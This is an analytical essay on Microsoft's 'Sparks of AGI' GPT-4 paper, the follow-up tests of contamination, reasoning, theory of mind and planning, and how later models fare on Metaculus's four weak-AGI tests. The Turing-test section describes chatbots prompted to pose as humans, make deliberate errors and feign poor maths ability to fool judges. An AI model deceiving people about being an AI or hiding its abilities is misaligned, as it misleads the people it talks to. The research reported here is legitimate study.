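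People may also apply a lower standard to language models than to simpler programs. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Position* that simple models also form internal representations that correlate with facts about the world. Researchers have often linked such correlations to human-like intelligence when they find them in a large language model, but not in a simpler one. Altmeyer and his colleagues concluded that conditions were ideal for seeing "sparks" that aren't real.

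Marcus also called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". Microsoft had an interest in the conclusion because it had invested heavily in OpenAI and had just launched a new version of its search engine, Bing, that used the model. Bubeck praised the new Bing in the interview where he discussed the paper, but he warned that it still made mistakes and that users should double-check its answers.

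Microsoft's financial interest in GPT-4 doesn't make the claim false, and the paper reports many of the model's failures, at greater length than a press release would. But because of that interest, readers will want someone outside the company to check the results. This was difficult because the public had no access to the version Microsoft tested. Marcus argued that scientists also could not test whether GPT-4 was reasoning or repeating its training data, because OpenAI kept that data secret.

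### Why the claim can't resolve

To turn the claim that GPT-4 showed sparks of AGI into a Metaculus question, someone would need to know what GPT-4 had to do to qualify, by what date, and what result would show that it had no sparks. The researchers specified none of this. The closest they came to a standard was saying that GPT-4's performance was "strikingly close to human-level", but they didn't specify which humans they meant or how close was close enough.

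Almost any evidence is compatible with the claim, because the researchers called GPT-4 both early and incomplete. If GPT-4 fails another test, that fits with its being incomplete, and if a later model passes, that fits with GPT-4 being early. The strongest evidence against the claim would be for language models to stop improving and another kind of system to reach AGI, since GPT-4 would then look less like an early version of AGI. Even then, the view could still have been a reasonable one to take in 2023, which is all the researchers claimed.

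Parts of the paper are easier to check. Anyone with access to both models could test whether GPT-4 beat ChatGPT on a given set of tasks. A tester could also build on Bubeck's remark about memory and learning by teaching a system to use an invented tool on Monday and asking it to use the tool on Tuesday without explaining it again. The tester would have to decide whether to let the system save notes and read them back, which a model can do without changing at all. Passing would settle whether the system is AGI only for people who agree with Bubeck, who acknowledged that many would also want an AGI to have a body and experience of the physical world.

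Bubeck named another possible milestone, an AI system proving a mathematical theorem that humans don't know how to prove. GPT-4 couldn't do this in March 2023. He thought it plausible that a later system would, and said there would be "no ambiguity" once it happened. Such a proof would be a good test of whether AI can produce new knowledge, but it would not show that GPT-4 had been an early AGI.

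### What Bubeck has said since

Bubeck later left Microsoft for OpenAI, according to the Computer History Museum's *Sébastien Bubeck*. Because he now works for the company whose model he assessed, readers have another reason to look for independent evidence when he talks about OpenAI's progress.

By April 2025 he was apparently saying that the paper's predictions had already come true. This comes from the show notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *AI Hell in a Handbasket* (2025), where Hanna and Bender gave his statement one line in a list of things to mock, so it is weak evidence of what he meant. He may have been referring to what the researchers wrote about AI's effects on society, or about the abilities later models would need. He can't have shown that the main claim came true, because it was a description of GPT-4 in 2023, not a prediction.

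Bubeck's more recent statements seem to be mostly about science and mathematics. Pulse Augur's *Sebastien Bubeck*, a page of what appear to be machine-written news summaries, says he predicted that by 2026 language models would be better than human researchers at formulating new scientific questions. It also reports an analysis by Bubeck and his OpenAI colleague Ernest Ryu, under a headline about mathematics as the path to AGI. If the summaries are accurate, he still considers mathematics as important as he did in 2023. The prediction about scientific questions at least has a date, though someone would still have to decide how to compare the models' questions with the researchers'.

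### How both statements can be true

The claim about sparks didn't conflict with the forecasts on Metaculus. Two of the four weak AGI tests require a system to take in images, and the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft tested took in only text, so it could not have passed them even if everything in the paper was true. Forecasters could accept all of Microsoft's findings and still expect the first system that passed all four tests to be about two years away.

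There is a contradiction only if one assumes that any early version of AGI can pass the four tests, and neither Microsoft's researchers nor the people who wrote the Metaculus question assumed this. Passing the tests also wouldn't show that a system had GPT-4's breadth, since a developer might have trained it for those four alone.

The paper could still affect a forecast. Someone who had thought of language models as mere autocomplete and found the experiments convincing had good reason to expect weak AGI sooner. They could also use the list of missing abilities to guess which test would be hard. A model that forgets everything between sessions can still sit a maths exam or chat to a judge for 25 minutes, but to learn a video game over as much as 100 hours of play, it has to retain what it learns, either by changing itself or by relying on other software to keep notes.

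## The evidence for sparks in GPT-4 and the tests that challenged it

The strength of Microsoft's evidence depends on whether GPT-4 was working out its answers or repeating things from its training data. The researchers argued mostly from examples, printing GPT-4's answer to a task and explaining why it impressed them. Other researchers then changed details in similar tasks or found newer problems, and checked whether the models still succeeded.

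### Why the researchers made up their own tasks

Bubeck distrusted published benchmarks, and on Microsoft Research's podcast he gave the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from Google. Its makers had hidden an identifying code in the files, and a model that can reproduce the code has probably trained on them. GPT-4 could reproduce it, and Bubeck concluded that the model had trained on all of BIG-bench. That goes too far, because GPT-4 could have learned the code from a single copied file. But even partial contamination was reason enough to distrust its score.

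Made-up tasks avoid this problem, but they make it easier to leave out failures. A benchmark has a fixed list of questions, so a researcher can't quietly drop the ones the model got wrong. Microsoft's team explored GPT-4 for several months, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Deccan Herald, and readers saw only what the team chose to publish. If a model produces a recognisable drawing one time in ten, someone who asks for twenty drawings has an 88% chance of getting at least one they can print. A printed success therefore shows that GPT-4 could do something, but not how reliably.

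Maarten Sap, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that the introduction to *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* calls its approach subjective and informal and concedes that it may not meet rigorous scientific standards. He thought big companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity. Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) quoted Talia Ringer, a professor at the University of Illinois, who found some of the phenomena interesting but the claims "really over-the-top". Both objected to how much the researchers had concluded from GPT-4's answers, though neither doubted that GPT-4 had produced them.

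Outsiders could test only the public version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had since fine-tuned to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output. Microsoft said this version was less powerful, so if it failed one of the paper's tasks, a defender could blame the difference between versions. Marcus, crediting the computer scientist Ernest Davis, added that OpenAI had begun including users' experiments in its training data, so a critic who typed in a new puzzle might make it unreliable for later tests.

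Marcus was right that nobody outside OpenAI could check whether a particular answer was new, but secrecy about the training data doesn't show that GPT-4 had memorised anything. To test for memorisation, researchers had to compare its results on two sets of tasks that were about equally hard, one of which it was much more likely to have seen. A model that works out its answers should do about equally well on both. Most of the follow-up studies make some version of this comparison.

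### The unicorn

The example that convinced Bubeck was a drawing of a unicorn. His three-year-old daughter loved unicorns, and one night he asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language mathematicians use to make diagrams by typing out shapes and coordinates. The result was crude, but it had a horn, a tail and the other parts of a unicorn in the right places. Bubeck judged the drawing by eye and took it as evidence that GPT-4 had the concept of a unicorn. He was "pretty sure" that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, and said that further experiments confirmed that GPT-4 had drawn it by itself.

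In one follow-up, the team deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program so that it drew a unicorn again, and GPT-4 succeeded. This is better evidence than the original drawing, because GPT-4 had to work out from the code which shape was the head and where a horn would go. It may have learned from TikZ drawings of horses, but applying that knowledge to a unicorn is much of what people mean by having the concept.

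Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested how far the ability went. They asked the public GPT-4 and three other models to write programs that drew objects such as a house, a penguin, a cake and a unicorn, first upright and then upside down or turned on their side. They banned built-in rotation commands, so the models had to work out the new positions. To check that the models understood the instruction, they also asked for a straight line along the top of the picture, a line that should move with everything else.

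In the examples Wu and colleagues published, GPT-4 put the line in the right place but often got the object wrong. It did not turn the house or the penguin, and the unicorns and cakes it did turn were hard to recognise. GPT-3.5 had a more basic problem, as the share of its programs that were valid fell from 99% for upright drawings to between 62% and 75% for the others. People probably draw worse upside down too, though the researchers suggested, without testing it, that people would manage with enough time. The results are compatible with GPT-4 having some idea of how a unicorn's parts fit together, but they count against Bubeck's stronger statement that it "really understands" what a unicorn is, if understanding includes being able to picture the animal from another angle.

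Asking a newer model to draw a unicorn in TikZ would be a poor test of it. The paper made the unicorn famous, so the training data probably now includes many TikZ unicorns.

### A book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail

The researchers also asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows, with gaps between them, and putting the laptop on top with the screen facing down and the keyboard facing up. The laptop would then provide a flat, rigid surface for the next layer. The answer startled the researchers because they had thought the puzzle required an intuitive understanding of the physical world.

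Anyone can assess this answer without access to GPT-4. Spreading the laptop's weight over nine eggs is a sensible and non-obvious idea, but eggs roll, and leaving gaps between them makes that worse. The only assessment the answer received was the researchers' reaction. One good answer doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have done equally well with a vase, six oranges and a tray.

Wu and colleagues tested a related skill more systematically. They described where objects were by compass direction and asked four models for the objects' coordinates, then changed the rules, for instance by swapping north and south or rotating the map. When the models were asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 did best on the normal map, but its score also fell the most when the directions changed. Of the changes, the models usually handled the north-south swap best, perhaps because some plotting software numbers its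 vertical axis downwards. GPT-4's answers therefore seem to have depended partly on conventions it had seen before. The test doesn't settle whether GPT-4 understood how eggs bear weight, because reading a map is a different skill.

### Coding problems from before and after the training cutoff

To test coding, Microsoft's team used a kind of benchmark made up of 100 problems that the practice site LeetCode had posted after 8 October 2022, when GPT-4's main training was over. GPT-4 solved them about as well as the site's human users. This answers the criticism that the researchers picked only favourable examples.

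Tests on another site, Codeforces, came out very differently. Codeforces holds programming contests and dates every problem. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported Horace He's finding that GPT-4 solved ten of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If it had been equally good at both, the chance of all ten successes falling among the older problems would have been about 1 in 185,000.

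Recent problems might have been harder, so Narayanan and Kapoor looked more closely at 2021. OpenAI said GPT-4's training data ended in September of that year. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September and solved none from after 12 September. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no counts, but contests are unlikely to have become so much harder within a week. When they gave GPT-4 only the title of a problem, it also produced a link to the contest the problem came from, with the round number off by one. It had no internet access, so it must have got the link from its training data.

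The two results are compatible if LeetCode's new problems were less original than Codeforces's. LeetCode specialises in job interview questions, which resemble one another and can circulate for years before somebody posts them. Codeforces runs contests, whose organisers try to set problems that nobody has seen. GPT-4 was apparently good at writing code for familiar kinds of problem but bad at inventing a method for an unfamiliar one. It had also done badly on recent Codeforces problems in OpenAI's own tests.

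Narayanan and Kapoor doubted the exam results too. To detect contamination, OpenAI had taken three random pieces of 50 characters from each question and searched the training data for exact matches. This method would have missed a copy of the question with different names and numbers. They also argued that even an uncontaminated exam is a poor guide to how useful a model will be at work, because exam questions are much more like each other than like a lawyer's or doctor's daily work. This objection applies more to OpenAI's evidence than to Microsoft's, since Bubeck's team had avoided relying on exams for similar reasons.

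Later language models can solve new contest problems of the kind GPT-4 failed. LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark released after GPT-4, collects problems as soon as a contest starts, before any solutions are online. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, OpenAI's o4-mini earned a rating of 1793 on it with one attempt per problem and 2334 with ten. These ratings work much like chess ratings, and a model would have to solve new problems to earn them. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored nearly 1,400 points higher in combinatorics than a version that doesn't. Reasoning helped very little on problems that depend on spotting one clever fact. Both models date from 2025, so language models can now do at least this well.

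### Mathematics

One of Bubeck's first requests to GPT-4 was for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The answer left him wondering "What is going on?" The poem uses a very old proof that appears in many textbooks. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so it must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. Since GPT-4 only had to turn this proof into verse, the poem is good evidence that it can write well but only weak evidence of mathematical skill.

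A harder proof in the paper shows how difficult it can be to mark such work. The problem concerns a function g. At one point GPT-4 has two numbers for which g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy, and it is considering the case where g(x) > x². It asserts that g(y) must be less than y², since otherwise g(x) + g(y) would be greater than 2xy, but it doesn't explain why. The missing reason is short. A square is never negative, so (x − y)² ≥ 0, which rearranges to x² + y² ≥ 2xy. If g(y) were at least y², then

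g(x) + g(y) > x² + y² ≥ 2xy,

which contradicts the starting assumption.

The researchers called GPT-4's proof correct. One reader thought one step was nonsense, then saw the missing lines and decided that the proof was incomplete rather than wrong. A teacher could ask a student for the reason behind such a step and learn whether the student had skipped something easy or bluffed. But asking GPT-4 would suggest to it that the step needs a reason, so a good answer wouldn't show that it had one when it wrote the proof.

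GPT-4 also made mistakes in arithmetic, though fewer when it wrote down the intermediate steps. With written steps, on sums such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157, it got every answer right for numbers up to 40 and 90% right for numbers up to 200. Most people would also want to work this sum out on paper, so the failure without written steps doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked a method. Bubeck thought it often went wrong by skipping a step. Developers have since trained models to write out their working without being told to.

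### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Contamination is only one way a model can score well without a general skill. A model might have learned to add numbers it has never seen in the ordinary way, without having learned what addition is. To detect this, Wu and colleagues took eleven tasks that language models could do and changed a rule in each, which changed the answers but not the method.

In base 9, for example, addition carries at nine instead of ten. In 35 + 48, the last digits add up to one nine with four left over, so the answer ends in 4 and the carry is 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 is 8, and the answer is 84. A model that ignored the instruction and added in base 10 would answer 83. The models might also fail because they hadn't understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues checked this separately with an easier question.

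| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Check that the model understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Give the next number in that base |
| Running a program | Python numbers the items in a list from 0 | An invented language, "ThonPy", numbers them from 1 | Look up an item in a simple list |
| Chess openings | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops change places | Say where those pieces start |
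| Logic | Premises that fit common sense | Premises that contradict it | Pick out the premise that is true |
| Guitar chords | Normal tuning | One or two strings at a different pitch | Name the first notes on each string |

GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did much worse under the altered rules. The other models also did worse, and some fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero in arithmetic. All of them did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in the rarely used bases 9 and 11. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with one that many guitarists use. Giving GPT-4 up to sixteen worked examples of addition in another base narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

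Microsoft's researchers had found the same weakness. When they gave GPT-4 software tools that did the reverse of what such tools normally do, it used them as if they were normal. This qualifies Bubeck's claim that GPT-4 could use a newly invented tool. It could do so when the tool worked in a familiar way.

GPT-4 did more than recite, however. On most tasks the models did better than chance under the altered rules, which they could not have done by memorising answers alone. When Wu and colleagues made a task harder, GPT-4's scores under the usual and the altered rules fell together, so performance under both seems to depend on some shared skill. They concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They also acknowledged that some of the altered tasks may be harder for anyone. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and a musician asked to name the fifth note of a tune in an unfamiliar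 key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it.

General skills that work less well in unfamiliar conditions are roughly what a reader would expect of GPT-4 from the phrase "early and incomplete". But a reader who took the paper to mean that GPT-4 could add, play chess or program the way a person can has reason to be less impressed.

We can't infer the size of the gap today from its size in 2023. Repeating the study exactly wouldn't measure it reliably either, because Wu and colleagues published their problems and the models' answers, and both may now be in the training data. A fair repeat would need problems altered in new ways.

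### Stories about what people believe

Psychologists test whether children understand other people's beliefs by telling them stories in which somebody is mistaken. In one story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally doesn't know this will say that Sally will look in the basket. Microsoft's researchers gave GPT-4 an updated version, in which Bob moves Alice's photo to another folder on a shared online drive without telling her. GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look in the old folder. Bubeck said that he couldn't distinguish GPT-4 from an adult in this respect. He had asked it for advice after an argument with his wife and found its answer thoughtful.

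A month before the paper came out, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, had shown how easily a model could pass such tests for the wrong reason. He examined GPT-3.5, which Michal Kosinski had found to do about as well as a nine-year-old on these tests. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn that is labeled "chocolate", and she can't see inside. Ullman looked at the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave for the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". He then changed the story so that Sam no longer had a good reason to believe the label.

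| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| Original, in which "chocolate" is correct | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that it is popcorn, and she believes her friend | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

GPT-3.5 did no better with a story about a cat. John puts the cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the basket, although Mark had moved the cat himself. It had probably learned the pattern that people in such stories look in the wrong place.

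Ullman chose his variations by hand and didn't report every one he tried, so the complaint about selected examples applies to him too. He anticipated it by arguing that if a machine answers a hundred problems such as 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should average the results and give it 99% for multiplication. The failure suggests that it never learned how to multiply. A few clear failures are enough to refute the claim that a model has a general method, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that it has part of the ability, which is closer to what Microsoft meant by "sparks".

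A correction in Ullman's paper shows how sensitive these experiments are to small changes in the prompt. He had also asked GPT-3.5 what Sam loves eating, and first reported that it got this wrong in the version with the transparent bag. He later discovered that his prompt contained an extra space. Without the space, the most likely answer was "popcorn", which is correct. A model whose answer changes with an extra space doesn't understand Sam very well, but an experimenter who tries only one wording can overestimate or underestimate what the model understands.

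Ullman's results also can't simply be applied to GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor had mentioned a business-school question that GPT-3.5 got wrong after small changes, and a reader who tried it on GPT-4 reported that the model answered correctly every time. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the research, describes a 2024 comparison in which GPT-4 matched people on stories about false beliefs and beat them at recognising irony, but adds that the stories were probably in the training data. GPT-4 also sometimes failed reworded versions of a harder test about what one person thinks another believes.

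Some of the failures may have little to do with beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story of the transparent container a little at a time to find where models went wrong. The models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model could accurately track what Sam knows and still miss this because it doesn't connect "transparent" with "Sam can see the popcorn". Developers might close this gap in common sense without changing how the model handles beliefs.

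Most of the evidence on whether models understand beliefs, even in the 2026 overview, comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it doesn't establish whether current models still fail. If they pass Ullman's stories, it could be because the stories were in their training data. Ullman foresaw this and apologised to future researchers in a footnote. He also thought a machine could pass every variation without understanding beliefs, because people judge a mind partly by the process behind its behaviour. For example, it would be rude to ignore a person who wishes us a nice day, but we can ignore a recorded message that says the same thing.

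### Planning

Microsoft and its critics largely agreed that GPT-4 was weak at planning. Besides Bubeck's puzzle about changing one digit in a sum, the researchers asked for a short poem whose last line repeats the words of the first in reverse order, with both lines making sense. "Love conquers fear" works as a first line because the poem can end with "Fear conquers love." Most first lines don't make sense in reverse, so a writer has to think of the ending before starting. GPT-4 wrote an ordinary first line and then couldn't go back to change it. It may also have had trouble with reversal itself, as it had with the reversed tools, so the poem isn't a pure test of planning.

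To take personal judgement out of such tests, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues used software from the field of automated planning in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). In a typical problem, a robot hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. The model writes a list of moves, and a program checks that every move is possible and that the blocks end up in the right place.

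Working alone, GPT-4 produced a correct plan about 12% of the time on average. This result is relevant to the stacking puzzle because both tasks involve putting objects on top of one another. With blocks, however, the experimenters set many problems and marked the answers strictly. A plan for blocks can read as well as the advice about the eggs and still contain an impossible move.

The evidence that a weakness outlasted GPT-4 is also strongest for planning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) describes language models as still brittle on planning benchmarks, even though the models and their ways of reasoning have improved. The studies it cites for this are from 2024 and 2025, so they don't cover the latest models. "Brittle" means that success on one problem is a poor guide to success on another, not that the models can't plan at all.

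The paper's analysis helps explain why. It uses a method from educational testing that infers abilities from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On a benchmark of eight kinds of planning task, two separate abilities fitted the answers better than one. If planning were a single ability, a model that did well on some questions should also do well on others of similar difficulty. With two abilities, a model could improve at one and not the other, so anyone asking whether language models can plan may need to specify which kind of planning they mean.

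### Weaknesses of GPT-4 and limits of language models

Each of these tests shows, at most, that a particular model failed under particular conditions. To conclude that language models can't do something, one needs a reason that applies to all of them. Thomas McCoy and colleagues proposed one in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), whose title is a response to that of Microsoft's paper. Autoregression means writing text one token at a time. They argued that a system trained to do this can be expected to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter.

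"Embers of Autoregression" tested whether GPT-4 does better when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words. It used simple ciphers such as rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along, so that "cat" becomes "png". The decoding rule works equally well for sense and nonsense, but GPT-4 decoded a cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Apparently it was partly decoding and partly guessing what somebody would probably have written.

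This is a better argument about language models in general than any list of GPT-4's mistakes, because it starts from how developers train them. But it implies only that models will tend to do worse at decoding unlikely sentences, and GPT-4 sometimes decoded them correctly. McCoy and colleagues also thought it remarkable that a system trained to predict the next word could decode rot-13 at all.

Bubeck was similarly cautious about the errors he had seen. When the team asked GPT-4 where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it gave the wrong gate. He said nobody yet knew whether developers could fix such errors or they were fatal to language models. The contest problems show why it was sensible to leave this open. By about 2025, models that still wrote one token at a time were solving problems unlike those they had read, though in 2023 one could have argued that a text predictor never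 would.

Whether a system can plan also depends on what counts as part of it. Valmeekam and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which a language model suggests plans and conventional planning software checks or repairs them. This worked better than the model alone. If a company sold the combination as one product, telling customers that it couldn't plan would be misleading, even though the language model inside it would be no better at planning than before.

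## GPT-4 and later systems on the four weak AGI tests

By early 2026, some people thought that existing AI had passed every test for weak AGI except the one based on a 1980s video game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI, posted on 14 February that three of the four tests had been passed: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4.

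Mollick credited the three passes to three different models, but the question requires a single system to pass all four tests. That might be a technicality, since a newer model can usually do what an older one did. More importantly, none of the three passes fully meets the written conditions.

### Winograd schemas

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on WinoGrande, the problem set that the question gives as an example. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it scored 87.5%, just short of the 90% pass mark. A model that guesses whenever it is stuck would need to solve 75% of the problems to score 87.5%, and 80% to score 90%.

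GPT-3 is an odd choice for this test, because even its successor, GPT-3.5, scored only 81.6% on WinoGrande. That is the score a system would get by solving about 63% of the two-choice problems and guessing on the rest. Mollick may have been thinking of the original Winograd schemas, but the question asks for a harder version.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 under fairly generous conditions. It showed the model five solved problems first, and it used a version from before the second stage of training, so the score is for a slightly different model from the one the public used. Contamination probably made little difference, because OpenAI checked a random sample of 1,000 problems and found only about 0.9% of them in the training data.

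A year later the best models were still just short. Anthropic reported 88.5% for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, also with five solved examples. Developers have since mostly stopped reporting WinoGrande scores for their flagship models because they prefer harder benchmarks. Today's models would very likely pass, because they reason much better than GPT-4 and can work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anyone with access to one could easily check. However, the problems have been online since 2019, so a pass would now be weaker evidence of common sense than it would have been in 2023. The criteria also allow a new set of similar problems, which would be a better test.

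### SAT mathematics

GPT-4 did much better on the SAT. It scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics, around the 89th percentile. A score of 600 would have been enough to pass this test in 2016, and GPT-3.5 scored 590.

OpenAI found four of the 58 questions in GPT-4's training data. Leaving them out lowered the score from 710 to the reported 700. GPT-4 answered 47 of the other 54 questions correctly, so its result didn't depend on those four.

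The way OpenAI presented the exam is a bigger problem. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* requires a system to take the exam "using just images of the exam pages". OpenAI gave GPT-4 the questions as text and only the figures as images, so GPT-4 never had to read a printed equation or work out which diagram belonged to which question.

OpenAI also ran the exam without the figures, replacing each with a meaningless file name, and GPT-4 still scored 690. The figures were the only part of the exam it had to view as images, and seeing them added just ten points. A version that could read the pages accurately would have passed easily, and GPT-4 could have misread many questions and still reached 600. But OpenAI hadn't shown that GPT-4 could read whole pages, so a strict judge in March 2023 would not have counted the result.

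Metaculus had not yet dropped its limit on SAT exams in the training data, and the same judge would have had trouble checking whether GPT-4 met it. Finding four questions from one exam is almost no evidence of how many other exams GPT-4 had trained on.

The exam also had to date from about 2015 to 2020, and OpenAI used recent official exams or practice exams from 2022–2023 study books. The choice of year may affect how many questions a model gets right. *GPT takes the SAT* (2024) tested GPT-4 on mathematics exams from different years, starting in 2008, and found that it did better on the later ones. The paper took this as a sign that the exam had become easier, but GPT-4 may instead have seen more of the later exams in training. An easier exam wouldn't necessarily make the weak AGI test easier, because the pass mark depends on how that year's students did.

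There is less later evidence than one might expect for such a well-known exam. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's next main model, on an SAT practice test. It answered 25 of 27 questions correctly in one mathematics module and 22 of 27 in the other, which the paper described as slightly worse than GPT-4. That comparison is invalid because it sets GPT-4o's share of correct answers, 87.04%, against GPT-4's scaled score of 700 divided by 800, or 87.5%. Leaving out the four questions that GPT-4 had seen, both models got 47 of 54 right.

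Models that accept images are now common, and the best are far better at mathematics than GPT-4 was. They would very likely pass an SAT paper given as photographs of its pages. Mollick was therefore right in substance about the SAT, although the result he credited to GPT-4 didn't meet the test's conditions.

### The Turing test

The Loebner Prize ended before GPT-4 existed, so any evidence has to come from other Turing tests. The best known are by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego. Their tests became more like the Loebner finals over time, but the choice of judges remains an important difference.

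The first study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), recruited volunteers through social media. Each judge chatted with a single partner for up to five minutes and decided whether it was a person or a program. The second, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), used the same arrangement with paid participants who each played only once, and described its result as the first robust demonstration of a pass. In 2025 Jones and Bergen switched to Turing's original design, in which a judge talks to a person and a program at the same time and has to pick the human. They later repeated this with longer conversations.

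| Test | Arrangement | Time limit | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner finals, 2018 | Person and chatbot together | 25 minutes | Four experts | No silver medal |
| Jones and Bergen, 2023 | One partner | 5 minutes | Volunteers, many games allowed | Judges took GPT-4 for human in 6% to 50% of games, depending on its instructions, and real people in 66% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | One partner | 5 minutes | Paid participants, one game each | Judges took GPT-4 for human in 54% of games and real people in 67% |
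| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | Person and program together | 5 minutes | Students and paid participants | Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the person in 73% of games |
| Later replication | Person and program together | 15 minutes | 205 paid participants | Judges picked GPT-5 over the person in 59% of games |

In the 2024 study, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, significantly less than the 67% for real people, which is also what a perfect imitation would have scored. If each judge had assessed both GPT-4 and a person this way and then had to pick the human, tossing a coin whenever the two assessments agreed, they would have picked GPT-4 about 44% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because a direct comparison might have revealed differences that judges missed when they saw one partner at a time.

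The results also depend heavily on who the judges are and how the experimenters set up the program. In 2023, GPT-3.5 fooled judges in at most 20% of games, compared with 22% for ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that Jones and Bergen used for comparison. In 2024, GPT-3.5 fooled them in 50% of games, almost as often as GPT-4, while ELIZA's rate stayed at 22%. A newer version of GPT-3.5 and a better prompt may account for some of the increase, but the judges were also different.

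GPT-4.5's 73% is much harder to dismiss, because judges in that study could compare the model directly with a person. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* reported that judges picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real participants. ELIZA got 23%, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B got 56%, which UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* described as statistically indistinguishable from the humans.

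Longer conversations don't seem to have helped judges much against these models. LLaMa got 56% in both the five-minute and the fifteen-minute games, while ELIZA dropped from 23% to 17%. GPT-4.5 got 73% in the five-minute games and GPT-5 got 59% in the fifteen-minute games, but these are different models, so the extra time may not explain the lower score.

### Why a chatbot has to hide what it can do

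GPT-4.5 reached 73% only when Jones and Bergen gave it a character to play, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. It did much worse when the prompt just told it that it was in a Turing test. GPT-4o, also without a character, got 21%, slightly less than ELIZA.

Unless it is told to act human, a modern chatbot is easy to recognize because it answers instantly in polished paragraphs and knows a great deal about everything. The most successful prompt in the 2023 study told GPT-4 to be young and sassy, type mostly in lowercase, make spelling mistakes and admit that it wasn't very knowledgeable. It also told GPT-4 that it was "pretty bad at math". The experimenters' software delayed each reply so that GPT-4 seemed to type at human speed.

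Spelling and grammar mistakes seem to help GPT-4 pass as human. With otherwise identical instructions, it passed in 35% of games when the prompt asked for few errors and in 50% when it asked for some. The 35% figure comes from only 57 games, so the true difference could be smaller, but the pass rate was also higher with some errors in two other comparisons in the study.

Judges encouraged this by concentrating on style. In the 2024 study, 43% of the reasons they gave concerned language, such as spelling and tone, and only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning, including complaints that the partner knew too much. Bergen has suggested that the test is no longer a good measure of raw brainpower, because AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people.

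The weak AGI question therefore requires one system to be good at mathematics for the SAT and, quite possibly, to pretend to be bad at it for the Turing test. A developer can arrange this by giving the same model different instructions for each test. The model didn't come up with the disguise itself, though. Bergen remarked that these models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that takes. A strict judge might object that the researchers had done part of the work. However, the criteria don't forbid instructions, and a chatbot would be hard to test without any.

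### What "reliably" would require

Even a perfect imitator would fool at least two of the four Loebner judges in only 11 of 16 contests, as the calculation for the silver medal showed. We can work out the same chance for real systems. If a chatbot has a probability p of fooling each judge, and the judges decide independently, its chance of winning silver is

1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³.

The two terms after the 1 are the chance that the program fools no judge and the chance that it fools exactly one. The table applies the formula to the rates from the studies in which judges compared a program with a person.

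| Chatbot | Chance of fooling each judge | Chance of silver |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, 5 minutes | 23% | 23% |
| A perfect imitator | 50% | 69% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, 5 or 15 minutes | 56% | 77% |
| GPT-5, 15 minutes | 59% | 81% |
| GPT-4.5, 5 minutes | 73% | 94% |

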